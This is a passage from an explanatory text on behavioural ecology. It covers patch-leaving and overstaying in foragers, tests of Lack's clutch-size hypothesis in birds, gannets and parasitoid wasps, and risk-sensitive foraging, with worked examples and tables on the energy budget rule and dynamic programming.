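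Real animals become more likely to leave a patch as its food runs out, so their departures are less random than they would be if the chance of leaving were constant. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalyzed three experiments in which 39 people collected milk in a computer game, 29 people collected berries in another, and eight rats pressed levers for sugar water. All three groups stayed longer in richer patches and in poorer environments, as the theorem predicts, but they also stayed longer than was optimal.

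An individual's stays in the same type of patch typically varied by 20 to 50 percent of their average length. Scholey and colleagues explained this with a model in which the chance of leaving depends on the current reward, r:

p(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + Br)).

B measures how strongly the reward keeps the forager in the patch, and c is a bias that does not depend on the reward. With the values of B and c that fit the human data, the model predicts that people's stays are about equally variable in rich and poor patches, even though the average stay differs. For the rats, whose rewards declined in a straight line instead of a curve, it predicts more variable stays in rich environments than in poor ones. Both predictions matched the data.

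This is good evidence that chance plays a part in the decision to leave, but weaker evidence about why the average stay is too long. Scholey and colleagues suggest that foragers give too much weight to the reward in the current patch, but they estimated that weight from the same stays it is supposed to explain.

### Learning about an uncertain habitat

A forager that does not know how good a patch is can gain by staying briefly to find out, even when its expected intake there is below average. Suppose that the average elsewhere is 1 unit per second, and that the current patch has a 20 percent chance of yielding 3 units per second for the next 20 seconds and is otherwise empty. The expected intake in the patch is 0.6 units per second, but after one more second the forager will know which kind of patch it is in. If the patch is good, staying for the full 20 seconds brings 40 units more than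 leaving. If it is empty, the forager has lost 1 unit. Staying the extra second therefore gains 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 1 = 7.2 units on average, although a forager that compared only the expected rates would leave.

The woodpeckers had to sample their patches because some were empty and they could not tell which. Yet they searched more holes than was optimal under the researcher's model. Animals may have to learn about the whole habitat as well as the current patch, and if so, experience should reduce their mistakes. Parasitic wasps overstayed less in poor patches as they gained experience, but pigeons' stays did not become less variable.

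In *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025) studied learning in eight mice. The mice ran along a track between two ports, each of which gave sugar water less and less often the longer a mouse stayed. The researchers varied how quickly the supply ran down and whether the track was 1 or 4 meters long. Mice stayed longer when the supply lasted longer or the track was longer, as the theorem predicts. They overstayed mainly when the supply ran down fast.

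Webb and colleagues compared several models by their typical error in predicting a stay when rewards came fairly regularly:

| Model | Typical error (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Each mouse always stays for its own average time | 4.88 |
| Marginal value theorem with the true conditions | 4.90 |
| Marginal value theorem with each mouse's supposed beliefs | 4.10 |
| Leave after a fixed time without a reward | 5.86 |
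| Leave after a fixed number of rewards | 6.57 |

The theorem predicted which changes would lengthen a stay, but its predictions of how long each stay would last were no better than assuming that each mouse never adjusted its stay. The predictions improved when Webb and colleagues assumed that the mice underestimated how quickly the supply ran down. They chose the beliefs that best fit the observed stays rather than measuring them, so the improvement shows only that mistaken beliefs could explain overstaying.

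The evidence that the mice learned is stronger. In sessions where rewards came irregularly, mice stayed longer when a lucky run made the patch seem better than it was. The best model combined a mouse's expectations about the habitat with its recent rewards in the current patch, and reduced the error to 3.54 seconds.

Nora Harhen and Aaron Bornstein proposed a similar explanation in 2023 for why people overstay. In their model, a forager has to work out what kinds of patches its environment contains. While it is unsure, it gives less weight to future rewards, so it stays longer in its current patch. People in their experiment adjusted to changes in the environment in ways that fit the model. A trained artificial forager with incomplete information also stayed too long, according to *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

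If uncertainty alone explained overstaying, foragers should improve with experience. Scholey and colleagues found that the variability of stays did not change significantly, in people or rats, between the first and second halves of their time in an environment. However, the sessions may have been too short for much more learning, and the average stay can improve while variability remains the same.

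### Preferring food now

A forager that leaves a patch has to travel before it eats again, so an animal that dislikes waiting should overstay. Kane and colleagues tested this by giving rats a foraging task and a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The same model of impatience, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, explained the rats' behavior in both. This is a model in which any delay makes a reward considerably less attractive, and longer delays reduce its value further.

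Even mild impatience can noticeably lengthen a stay. If the forager in the example counts food from other patches at about three-quarters of its value, it will stay 30 seconds instead of 20. Researchers can measure impatience in a separate task, which gives this explanation an advantage over the one based on the mice's mistaken beliefs. It does not explain why selection would favor impatience, though an animal in the wild may lose a delayed meal to a competitor or a predator.

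### Animals that settle for enough

In 1992 David Ward argued that biologists should consider satisficing, or doing just well enough, as an alternative to optimal foraging. A satisficing animal might stay in a mediocre patch because the patch meets its minimum requirements.

Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, objected that satisficing predicts nothing unless someone specifies the minimum, since any animal that is still alive has met its minimum requirements so far. They also rejected Ward's use of their own experiments on ants. Colonies fed full-strength food had not grown significantly faster than colonies fed the same food at half strength, so Ward argued that a colony could satisfice by treating the two alike. But when colonies could choose between safe patches, they preferred the stronger food.

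When the better food came with a greater risk of death, the ant colonies' choices depended on both energy and safety. The expected effect on colony growth explained 82 percent of the variation in how much they used the risky patch. They used both patches equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the ants that died getting it. This is strong evidence against a simple version of satisficing, in which ants ignore any improvement beyond an adequate diet.

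Carmel and Ben-Haim answered the charge of vagueness with a model. Their forager estimates that it will gain g₀ per minute if it stays and g₁ if it moves, but it doesn't know how wrong these estimates are. Moving uses c units of energy, and the forager needs at least M units in the t minutes that remain. It chooses the option that can go most wrong and still provide enough. The largest proportional shortfall it can survive is

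staying: 1 − M / (g₀t)
moving: 1 − (M + c) / (g₁t).

Suppose that g₀ is 1, g₁ is 1.2, t is 100 and c is 10. Moving should bring in 110 units and staying only 100, so a forager that maximizes energy moves. A cautious forager that needs only 30 units stays, because staying meets its needs as long as the food falls no more than 70 percent short of the estimate, while moving does so only up to 67 percent. If it needs 70 units, the limits are 30 percent for staying and 33 percent for moving, so it moves. The journey uses 10 units however poor the new patch is, and this matters most when the forager's needs are small.

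Carmel and Ben-Haim counted 19 of 26 studies as support for their model, four as support for the theorem and three as contradicting both. But 24 of the studies came from Nonacs's survey, and the pair had built their model with overstaying in mind. By Maynard Smith's rule, the model has to predict something other than overstaying before these results count as confirmation. Carmel and Ben-Haim also could not measure the minimum requirement in any of the studies. They inferred that it was low from the comfortable conditions in which researchers kept the animals.

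The model makes the testable prediction that an animal with greater needs should leave sooner. The blue jays overstayed more after eating, which fits this prediction but also fits Nonacs's simulations. The model retains part of the optimality approach, since the forager still maximizes the error it can tolerate.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could vary each proposed cause of overstaying without changing the theorem's prediction. For instance, rats could feed at computer-controlled ports with the gain curve from the example and a 10-second trip between ports, so that the best stay is always 20 seconds.

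| Proposed cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete learning | Keep conditions the same for several weeks | Overstaying gradually decreases |
| Poor timing | Turn on a light after 20 seconds | Overstaying decreases sharply |
| Danger in moving | Cover the route between ports | Overstaying decreases |
| Preference for immediate food | Measure each rat's impatience in a separate task | Impatient rats overstay most |
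| Settling for enough | Increase the amount of food each rat needs | Overstaying decreases |

A light could also teach a rat about the habitat, so the experimenter should introduce it only after weeks of stable conditions, when further experience no longer changes the rat's behavior. The rats would need separate training to learn what the light means. If their stays remain just as variable with the light on, they are probably choosing at random, as Scholey and colleagues propose, rather than misjudging the time.

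Satisficing and Nonacs's explanation both predict that hungrier animals leave sooner, so changing the rats' hunger alone would not distinguish them. The experimenter should therefore vary hunger both with the route covered and with it exposed. If rats stay longer to avoid danger, hunger should make much less difference when the route is covered. If they are only making sure of a minimum amount of food, hunger should make about the same difference in both cases.

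## Clutch size: why birds lay fewer eggs than predicted

Clutch size is the number of eggs a bird lays in one nesting attempt. Many birds lay fewer eggs than the simplest model predicts, a problem for the model much like overstaying. Biologists have proposed several changes to the model, and they can test some of them by moving eggs and chicks between nests.

### Lack's hypothesis

David Lack argued in 1947 that selection favors the clutch size from which an individual pair raises the most surviving young. Parents with more chicks have less food for each one, so each is less likely to survive. Many biologists at the time thought instead that birds kept their clutches small so that the population would not exhaust its food.

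Suppose that each egg in a clutch of n has a probability of 0.20 − 0.01n of becoming a recruit, meaning a young bird that survives to breed. The expected number of recruits is then

n(0.20 − 0.01n),

which is highest when n = 10. This is Lack's prediction, and it is correct if a bird breeds only once. In 1974 Eric Charnov and John Krebs pointed out that a bird that can breed again should also consider its own future. If each egg lowers the parent's future reproduction by 0.04 recruits, the parent should maximize

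n(0.20 − 0.01n) − 0.04n = n(0.16 − 0.01n),

and the best clutch is 8.

| Eggs | Recruits from this clutch | Loss of future recruits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Near Lack's optimum, adding or removing two eggs changes the number of recruits by only 4 percent, so even slight harm to the parent can noticeably shift the best clutch size. Effects this small are hard to detect. *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds* (Nur 1988) gives an example with realistic values for tits, in which a difference between 44 and 40 percent in the parents' annual survival shifts the best brood size from 11 to 9. That difference in survival would not be statistically significant even with 1,000 birds in each group.

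### Adding chicks to the nest

Much of the evidence comes from great tits in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, where biologists have monitored nest boxes since 1947. The birds laid about 8.5 eggs on average in the 1960s and 1970s, but clutches of about 12 seemed to produce the most surviving young.

In the standard experiment, researchers add chicks to some nests, remove them from others and compare the results. In *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, Vander Werf (1992) combined 42 studies of enlarged broods. Significantly more young left the enlarged broods than the normal ones (P = 0.016), so parents could raise more chicks than they had laid eggs. Vander Werf concluded that the evidence did not support Lack's hypothesis.

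This rules out the idea that parents cannot raise more chicks to the age of leaving the nest. It is weaker evidence against Lack's hypothesis, because young birds that leave underweight may die in their first winter. Many of the experiments also used nest boxes. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, noted that boxes reduce predation, and large broods in open nests may attract predators by making more noise. Experiments with boxes may therefore overstate how well large broods do in open nests.

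### Does each bird lay its own best number?

Göran Högstedt, who studied magpies, suggested in 1980 that there is no single best clutch for a population. A pair on a good territory can feed more chicks, so it should lay more eggs. In the formula for recruits, let the 0.20 vary with the territory and ignore the cost to the parents:

| Territory | Value in place of 0.20 | Best clutch | Recruits | Recruits with two eggs more or fewer |
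|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.12 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.16 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Good | 0.20 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Each of these birds is already laying the number of eggs that is best for it, as the individual optimization hypothesis proposes. A biologist who only watched them would see an average clutch of 8 and the most recruits from clutches of 10, and might wrongly conclude that most of them should lay more. The hypothesis could also help explain why clutches do not grow over the generations, even though clutch size is partly heritable and birds with large clutches often leave more young. Much of the advantage of those birds may come from food or territory, which are not inherited genetically.

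Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, tested the hypothesis on 1,392 great tit nests over ten years, after changing the number of young in 575 of them. Nests with at least two extra chicks averaged 10.96 fledglings, compared with 8.68 in control nests and 5.68 in nests with at least two fewer chicks. Fledgling counts alone would have supported Vander Werf's conclusion. But the number of recruits peaked at 0.42 chicks above the parents' original clutch, and this difference was not significantly different from zero.

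The researchers classified nests by comparing the number of chicks they ringed with the number of eggs laid. The group with fewer chicks therefore included nests that had lost eggs or young naturally, perhaps for reasons that also harmed the survivors. These made up at least 171 of the group's 579 nests. But when the researchers left out nests with such losses, the best outcome was at 0.44 extra chicks, almost the same as with them included.

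This is good evidence, because Högstedt had stated the prediction two decades earlier and it could have failed. However, the hypothesis has had less support in other studies. Godfray and colleagues recount that Nur had earlier reached the opposite conclusion from Pettifor's team when the two analyzed the same great tit data with different statistics. Tinbergen and Both (1999), in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, gave the same number of chicks to great tits that had laid different numbers of eggs. The hypothesis predicts that birds that had laid more eggs would do better with these chicks, but the results did not confirm this.

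*Does coping style predict optimization?* (2015) compared "reactive" and "proactive" female great tits. Reactive females, which should keep better track of local conditions, did best with their natural number of chicks, while proactive females did best with enlarged broods. If other researchers can repeat this result, it could explain some of the disagreement, since populations may differ in their mix of the two types. But that explanation would be another adjustment to the theory and would need its own test. *Clutch-Size Manipulations in Yellow-Headed Blackbirds* noted that researchers had often used individual optimization to explain results after the fact, with little conclusive evidence for it.

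Some birds lay more eggs than predicted. In *Is the small clutch size of a Corsican blue tit population optimal?*, Blondel, Maistre and colleagues (1998) found that young from reduced broods were of better quality and that their parents had apparently laid too many eggs. Raising more chicks did no detectable harm to the parents, and including such harm in the model would have made the fit worse.

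### Costs that appear later

Charnov and Krebs's explanation requires that raising a large brood harm the parents' later survival or reproduction. Nur tested for such harm by randomly giving pairs of blue tits in Wytham 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 chicks. Over three years, females with 3 chicks survived more than twice as well as females with 15, judging by recaptures. Nur found no such effect in one of the years, or in males. The next year, parents that had raised large broods also had fewer young survive for three months after leaving the nest.

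The Wytham great tits gave a less consistent result. In *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment*, Boyce and Perrins (1987) reported an experiment in which they had enlarged or reduced 527 broods over 12 years. Nur gives these survival rates for the females:

| Change in brood | Females that survived |
|---|---|
| Four fewer chicks | 63% |
| Three fewer chicks | 42% |
| Three more chicks | 45% |
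| Four more chicks | 40% |

Nur suspected that the 42 percent figure was the odd result, in which case large broods do lower survival. If the odd result was the 63 percent figure instead, there is little sign that they do.

In 1988 Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland reported that collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland laid fewer eggs in later years if they had raised enlarged broods. The daughters from those broods also laid fewer eggs. Pairs that had kept their original number of chicks did best overall. Counting only the fledglings, or even the young that survived to breed, would have missed these later reductions in egg laying.

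These experiments tested the revised model independently, because they measured harm to the birds instead of inferring it from small clutches. It is less clear whether the harm is large enough to explain the small clutches. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 experimental estimates of parental survival with 20 from natural clutches, covering 30 species. Each added chick reduced a parent's odds of survival by about 5 percent, which would lower a 44 percent chance to just under 43 percent. The confidence interval ran from a reduction in the odds of about 13 percent to an increase of about 4 percent.

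Parents with naturally larger clutches tended to survive better, so the drop in survival caused by a larger clutch showed up only in experiments. Nur's 1988 model had predicted this pattern, since the females in the best condition should lay the most eggs and still survive best.

Winder and colleagues calculated that if each chick reduced parental survival by 5 percent, parents would usually still have more young over their lifetimes by raising larger broods. They concluded that parental survival cannot explain clutch size. But when they assumed a reduction of 14 percent, just outside the confidence interval, parents with larger broods had fewer young over their lifetimes in almost every case. Their calculation also assumes that the extra young do as well as the others, so it leaves out Lack's original reason for limiting a clutch. It is evidence that parental survival does not explain clutch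 size by itself, but not that birds would gain from laying more eggs.

Parents may also protect themselves in ways that harm their chicks. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, combined 62 experiments on 31 species. Parents fed enlarged broods more often and reduced broods less often, but estimates of the amount of food delivered showed no clear change, perhaps because parents that made more trips brought smaller prey. If so, measuring only the parents' survival would miss some of the harm from a large brood. McKinnon and colleagues also pointed out that the number of chicks in a nest never increases naturally after hatching, so parents have not evolved to cope with added chicks.

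### The cost of the eggs

Adding chicks to a nest cannot measure everything parents lose by producing a larger clutch, because they get the extra chicks without laying or incubating the eggs. In the worked example, suppose that 0.03 of the 0.04 lost per egg comes from laying and incubation and only 0.01 from feeding the chick. An experimenter who moves chicks will detect only the 0.01 and calculate a best clutch of 9.5. A bird that lays 8 eggs will then seem to lay too few, even though 8 is its best clutch when all the losses are counted.

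Visser and Lessells (2001), in *The costs of egg production and incubation in great tits (Parus major)*, measured the missing costs by enlarging broods in three ways. Some females received extra chicks, some had to incubate extra eggs, and some had to both lay and incubate them. They measured a female's fitness as her own survival plus half the number of her recruits, since each recruit carries half her genes. Fitness was highest for females that received chicks and lowest for those that laid the extra eggs. The groups differed in female survival but not in the number of recruits.

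De Heij, Van Den Hout and Tinbergen (2006), in *Fitness cost of incubation in great tits*, changed the number of eggs only during incubation. Incubating extra eggs did not harm the chicks from the first clutch, but it made the pair's second clutch that season less successful. In two of the three years, it also reduced the parents' survival. Brood experiments in that population had suggested that selection favored larger clutches, but in the two years when parental survival fell, the loss of fitness from incubating extra eggs was large enough to make an intermediate clutch best.

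Of the repairs to Lack's model in birds, including the cost of eggs has the best independent support. The researchers measured this cost directly and found it large enough to change the predicted clutch size. The cost did not appear in the third year, when few pairs laid a second clutch, so modelers cannot assume that it is the same every season.

### Good years and bad years

Boyce and Perrins preferred to explain the smaller clutches by variation between years rather than by costs to the parents. They found that years in which few young survived reduced the breeding success of birds with large clutches much more than that of birds with small ones. A tendency to lay many eggs can therefore become rarer over time even if it produces more young in an average year.

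For example, suppose good and bad years alternate. The table shows the factor by which the number of birds with each tendency changes in a year.

| Clutch | Good year | Bad year | Average | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The larger clutch has the higher average, but growth over several years depends on multiplying the yearly figures. Biologists therefore use the geometric mean, which for two years is the square root of the product. It is about 1.02 for a clutch of 8 and 0.92 for a clutch of 10. At those rates, birds that lay 8 increase by about half in 20 years, while birds that lay 10 fall to a fifth of their original number.

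Boyce and Perrins reported that this measure best predicted the average clutch in Wytham, and that a cost to adult survival was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain it. But the average clutch was what needed explaining, so by Maynard Smith's rule the fit does not also confirm the change of measure. Godfray and colleagues thought the definition of fitness needed further study, because great tits can breed in several years. A parent that survives a bad season can breed again, so that season is less damaging than in the table.

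Later results from great tits give the explanation little support. If it were right, enlarged broods should produce more recruits than normal ones in good years. Pettifor and colleagues found no year in which enlarged broods produced significantly more, but they could have missed a modest advantage because there were so few recruits in a single year.

In *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs*, Bliard, Martin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,287 Wytham broods from 58 years. Larger broods contained lighter chicks in all conditions. In crowded years, or when the spring was cold or dry, broods of heavier chicks tended to produce more recruits. This suggests that harsh years could hurt large broods through chick weight, which should make the correlation between brood size and recruitment more negative. But the correlation stayed near zero in all conditions.

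That result is not decisive either, because the estimates were uncertain, a correlation can miss an optimum in the middle of the range, and the researchers did not assign broods at random. A better test would compare populations. If bad years keep clutches small, the difference between the average clutch and the most productive one should be greatest in populations where conditions vary most from year to year.

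### The gannet's second chick

Gannets are large seabirds that lay a single egg. In the 1960s Bryan Nelson gave a second egg or chick to pairs on the Bass Rock, off Scotland, and most of them raised both young. Gannets should therefore lay two eggs, according to the simplest version of Lack's hypothesis.

One explanation is evolutionary lag. People killed gannets in large numbers for centuries, so each bird may have had more fish available when Nelson did the experiment than when the one-egg clutch evolved. The growth of many colonies in the twentieth century fits this idea, but it does not show that gannets in the past could not feed two chicks.

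The rival explanation is that twins leave the nest too light. A young gannet gets no food from its parents after it flies down to the sea, and has to live on its fat while it learns to fish. M. J. F. Jarvis found in 1974 that twins of a related South African gannet left the nest lighter than single chicks. But if both twins leave the nest, their lower weight favors laying one egg only if it makes each twin less than half as likely to survive as a single chick.

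Twins have to survive better than that if raising them also harms the parents. Suppose that a gannet normally has a 94 percent chance of surviving each year, and that raising twins every year would lower it to 92 percent. The bird could then expect about 12.5 breeding seasons instead of 16.7. Twins would have to produce a third more recruits per season to make up for the lost seasons, so each twin would have to be at least two-thirds as likely to survive as a single chick. This explanation is plausible because Winder and colleagues found that each added chick reduced parents' survival most in species with small clutches.

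A biologist could choose among these explanations by ringing single chicks and twins, following them until they breed, and tracking their parents. If pairs that raise twins leave more breeding young over their lifetimes, gannets would do better with two eggs under present conditions, and lag becomes more likely. If those pairs leave fewer, one egg is already the better clutch size, and lag isn't needed to explain it.

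### Wasps short of hosts or short of eggs

Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on another insect, which their larvae eat. The mother usually leaves after laying, so she does not feed her young. Suppose one egg in a host produces 0.9 surviving young on average, two produce 1.4, three produce 1.5 and four produce 1.4. A wasp that rarely finds a host should lay three eggs, as Lack's hypothesis predicts. A wasp with plenty of hosts but few eggs should lay one in each, because that gives her the most young per egg. If laying takes long enough, the marginal value theorem also applies, and she should leave the host once another egg would add too few surviving young for the time it takes.

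In the few experiments on insects and other invertebrates that Godfray and colleagues reviewed in 1991, clutches were considerably smaller than Lack's hypothesis predicts. A shortage of eggs could explain this. Jay Rosenheim and David Rosen tested this in one wasp species by storing the wasps at different temperatures, which varied their egg supply, before giving them hosts. Egg supply was the most important influence on clutch size, which supports the explanation in that species.

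Some wasps lay a single egg that divides into up to several thousand genetically identical larvae. The mother uses only one egg however many larvae develop, and the larvae have no genetic reason to compete with one another. Lack's original hypothesis should therefore apply to these wasps without modification, and they do have the largest broods of any parasitoids.

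## Risk, hunger and models that depend on the animal's state

The best clutch size for a parasitoid wasp depends on how many eggs she has left. A bird's best feeding site can depend on how much energy it has stored and how long it has until dark. State-dependent models take such conditions into account. The simplest one concerns a hungry bird choosing between a steady supply of food and an unpredictable one.

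### Variable food

In this branch of foraging theory, "risk" means variation in the food itself, not danger from predators. Suppose one feeder always gives one seed, while another gives two seeds or none with equal probability. An animal that prefers the first feeder is risk averse, and one that prefers the second is risk prone (Houston and Rosenström 2023, *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*). Both feeders give one seed per visit on average, so a forager that maximizes its long-term rate of energy intake should have no preference.

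Variation matters if fitness does not rise in proportion to food. If the second seed benefits the bird less than the first, going without does more harm than an extra seed does good, so the bird should choose the steady feeder. It should choose the variable feeder if the second seed benefits it more.

### The energy budget rule

A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so it needs a certain amount of energy at dusk to survive until morning. In 1981 David Stephens worked out what such a bird should do. Let R be the energy it needs, and suppose that its reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that it falls short is

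P(shortfall) = Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. It rises with z, so the bird should choose the option with the lowest z. If the bird expects more than it needs, z is negative, and a smaller σ lowers it further. If the bird expects less than it needs, z is positive, and a larger σ lowers it towards zero. Under the resulting energy budget rule, a bird choosing between two options with the same mean should take the less variable one if the mean is enough and the more variable one if it is not.

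The table shows the chance of a shortfall for a bird that needs 10 units.

| Mean reserves at dusk | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 2% | 31% |
| 8 | 98% | 69% |

When the steady option has a mean of 8, the bird has a 98 percent chance of a shortfall if it chooses that option, and will almost certainly die. It should therefore choose the variable option, even if that gives less food on average. For example, a variable option with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4 lowers the chance of a shortfall to 77 percent.

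### Caraco's juncos

In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, avoided variable food when they could expect enough for the day, and that the same birds preferred it when they could not. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) extended the test to four dark-eyed juncos, a related species.

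At 10°C, a dark-eyed junco ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. It ate about 163 in the first hour and a half, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco then withheld food for one to four hours before feeding the bird at a fixed rate. In each experiment, the bird visited two feeding stations 12 times each to learn what they offered, then chose freely between them 25 times. For example, one station might always give three seeds and the other either none or six. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of the same station as a preference.

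| | Positive budget | Balanced budget | Negative budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without food | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seeds per hour afterward | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| Seeds expected by dusk (602 needed) | 900 | 585 | 270 |
| Experiments | 34 | 30 | 20 |
| Bird preferred constant food | 26 | 11 | 0 |
| Bird preferred variable food | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| No significant preference | 6 | 16 | 1 |

The result clearly matched the prediction. In a later experiment, Caraco and colleagues (1990) changed the birds' needs instead of their food. Bateson (2002) describes the experiment in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between three seeds and a gamble on none or six. They were risk averse at 19°C, when three seeds per trial were enough to maintain their weight, and risk prone at 1°C, when three were not enough.

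However, gambling probably could not have saved Caraco's hungry birds. If a bird had stayed on the schedule of 60 seeds per hour until dusk and always fed at the station that gave nothing or double, it would have got 540 seeds only by winning every time. Its total would have been much closer to 270, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over some 90 choices that each yield either none or six seeds. A junco can live off its fat for a while, so it may survive on fewer than 602 seeds, but the gamble would have made a difference only if the true requirement was near 270. The birds may have followed a rule of thumb that works when a bird has only a few chances left to feed.

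### How often the switch appears

Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, tabulated 59 studies of animals choosing between more and less variable food, covering 28 species, including insects, fish, birds and mammals. When the amount of food varied, most animals were risk averse or indifferent. When the delay before the food varied, they almost always preferred the variable option. The energy budget rule does not obviously explain this difference.

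The evidence for the switch was mixed. In two experiments in the 1990s, researchers changed how much food starlings got and found no effect on their preferences. In 2013 Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the experiments that had tested the rule with variable amounts. According to Houston and Rosenström, only 10 of the 35 experiments showed the predicted switch.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defended the rule. They pointed out that it failed more often in larger species, which can survive a bad day more easily than a small bird in winter. They also argued that the rule should hold only when a bird is close to the threshold. In the table for a bird that needs 10 units, choosing the wrong option lowers the chance of survival by 29 percentage points if the mean is 12, but by less than one point if the mean is 20. Selection would be very weak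 at a mean of 20, and Lim and colleagues regard aversion, indifference and even gambling as compatible with the theory when selection is that weak.

The arithmetic is right, but researchers can use it to explain away almost any failure of the rule unless they measure beforehand how far the animal is from the threshold. It also weakens the rule's best evidence. Caraco's well-fed juncos could expect about 300 seeds more than they needed, so neither station put them in much danger of a shortfall. By Lim and colleagues' reasoning, the birds' preferences should have been weak, but they were strong.

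The order of an animal's choices provides another test of the energy budget rule. A hungry bird that gambles and loses is even further from its target, so it has more reason to gamble again. Houston and Rosenström showed that under the rule an animal should never leave the variable option because of a loss, but monkeys and people often do. Many experimenters average an animal's choices over a session, which hides this pattern.

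### Remembered amounts and delays

Kacelnik and others have proposed that risk sensitivity is a side effect of how animals perceive and remember quantities. By Weber's law, the smallest difference an animal can notice is proportional to the quantities it compares, so it can tell two seeds from three more easily than 22 from 23. Scalar utility theory applies this to memory by assuming that an animal remembers a reward of size m with a random error whose standard deviation is γm, where γ is a constant. The theory also assumes that the animal recalls one past reward from each option and chooses the option with the larger remembered reward.

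Bateson and Kacelnik (1995), in *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*, gave starlings a choice between five units of food and a gamble on three or seven. Kacelnik later estimated γ at 0.4 for starlings. With that value, a memory of three units seems larger than a memory of five about 20 percent of the time, and a memory of seven seems larger about 72 percent of the time. On average, the gamble seems larger 46 percent of the time, so a starling should choose the fixed option slightly more often. If the numbers were delays in seconds, the bird would prefer the smaller one, so by the same calculation it should choose the variable option slightly more often. The theory therefore explains why animals tend to avoid variable amounts but seek variable delays.

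In the other half of the experiment, both options gave five units of food. The fixed delay was 20 seconds, and the variable delay was 2.5 or 60.5 seconds with equal probability. The starlings chose the variable option more often, although its average delay was 31.5 seconds. Bateson explains this by a currency called short-term rate. A bird that uses it calculates the food per second for each reward separately and then averages the results:

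fixed: 5/20 = 0.25
variable: ½ (5/2.5 + 5/60.5) ≈ 1.04

The quick reward dominates the average, so the variable option seems about four times as good. A bird that judges options this way would be indifferent between the variable option and a fixed delay of 4.8 seconds. Scalar utility theory predicts indifference at 12.3 seconds, so experiments can distinguish the two accounts. According to Bateson, experiments on starlings have given quantitative support to the short-term rate account.

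Scalar utility theory also has exceptions. It always predicts that animals will prefer a fixed reward to a gamble with the same mean and two equally likely outcomes. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies that found the opposite in animals including pigeons, rats, Siberian jays, macaques and people. Preferences also change with the procedure. In a 2022 study, gorillas and orangutans were indifferent when one cup might or might not hide a reward, but gambled when the reward was under one of several cups, although the odds were the same. Rhesus macaques have often gambled in laboratories but were risk averse when foraging in a large enclosure.

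Psychological and evolutionary explanations are compatible. In 2000 Sharoni Shafir proposed that an animal's energy budget determines which option it prefers, while Weber's law determines how strongly it prefers it. This could explain why preferences vary so much in strength, but it still requires animals to switch preference when their energy budget changes, which most experiments have not found.

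### Working backward from dusk

In the simplest version of the energy budget rule, a bird chooses one option and keeps to it all day. A real bird can switch options during the day depending on how much food it has found. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and separately Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, showed behavioral ecologists how to model such sequences of choices with dynamic programming, the method Nonacs later applied to foraging in patches.

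The modeler first specifies the animal's state, such as its energy reserves, and divides time into steps. At each step the animal has a list of possible actions, each with known chances of death and of changes in state. The modeler also needs a terminal reward, the value of ending the last step in each possible state. If the value V(x, t) is the number of surviving young that an animal in state x can expect from time t onward, then

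V(x, t) = the largest value, over all actions, of [young produced now + average V at time t + 1].

The right-hand side contains the value at the next step, so the modeler solves the equation for the last step first and then works backward.

Suppose a small bird has three periods left to feed before dusk. Its state is the number of food items it still needs to survive the night. In each period, it can feed in cover or in the open. In cover, it is safe and has a 50 percent chance of finding an item. In the open, a hawk has a 10 percent chance of killing it, but if it survives, it always finds an item. Once it has enough food, it rests in safety. The terminal reward is 1 if the bird is alive at dusk with all the food it needs, and 0 otherwise.

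In the last period, a bird that needs one item has a 50 percent chance of survival in cover and a 90 percent chance in the open, so it should go into the open. A bird that needs two items can't get them in time.

With two periods left, a bird that needs one item can try the cover first and still use the open later if it fails:

cover: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95
open: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

A bird that needs two items can't afford to fail:

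cover: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45
open: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

With three periods left, the bird that needs two items can use these results:

cover: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.88
open: 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

The full solution gives the best choice and the chance of survival for every combination:

| Items needed | Three periods left | Two periods left | One period left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover, 97.5% | Cover, 95% | Open, 90% |
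| 2 | Cover, 88% | Open, 81% | Cannot survive |
| 3 | Open, 73% | Cannot survive | Cannot survive |

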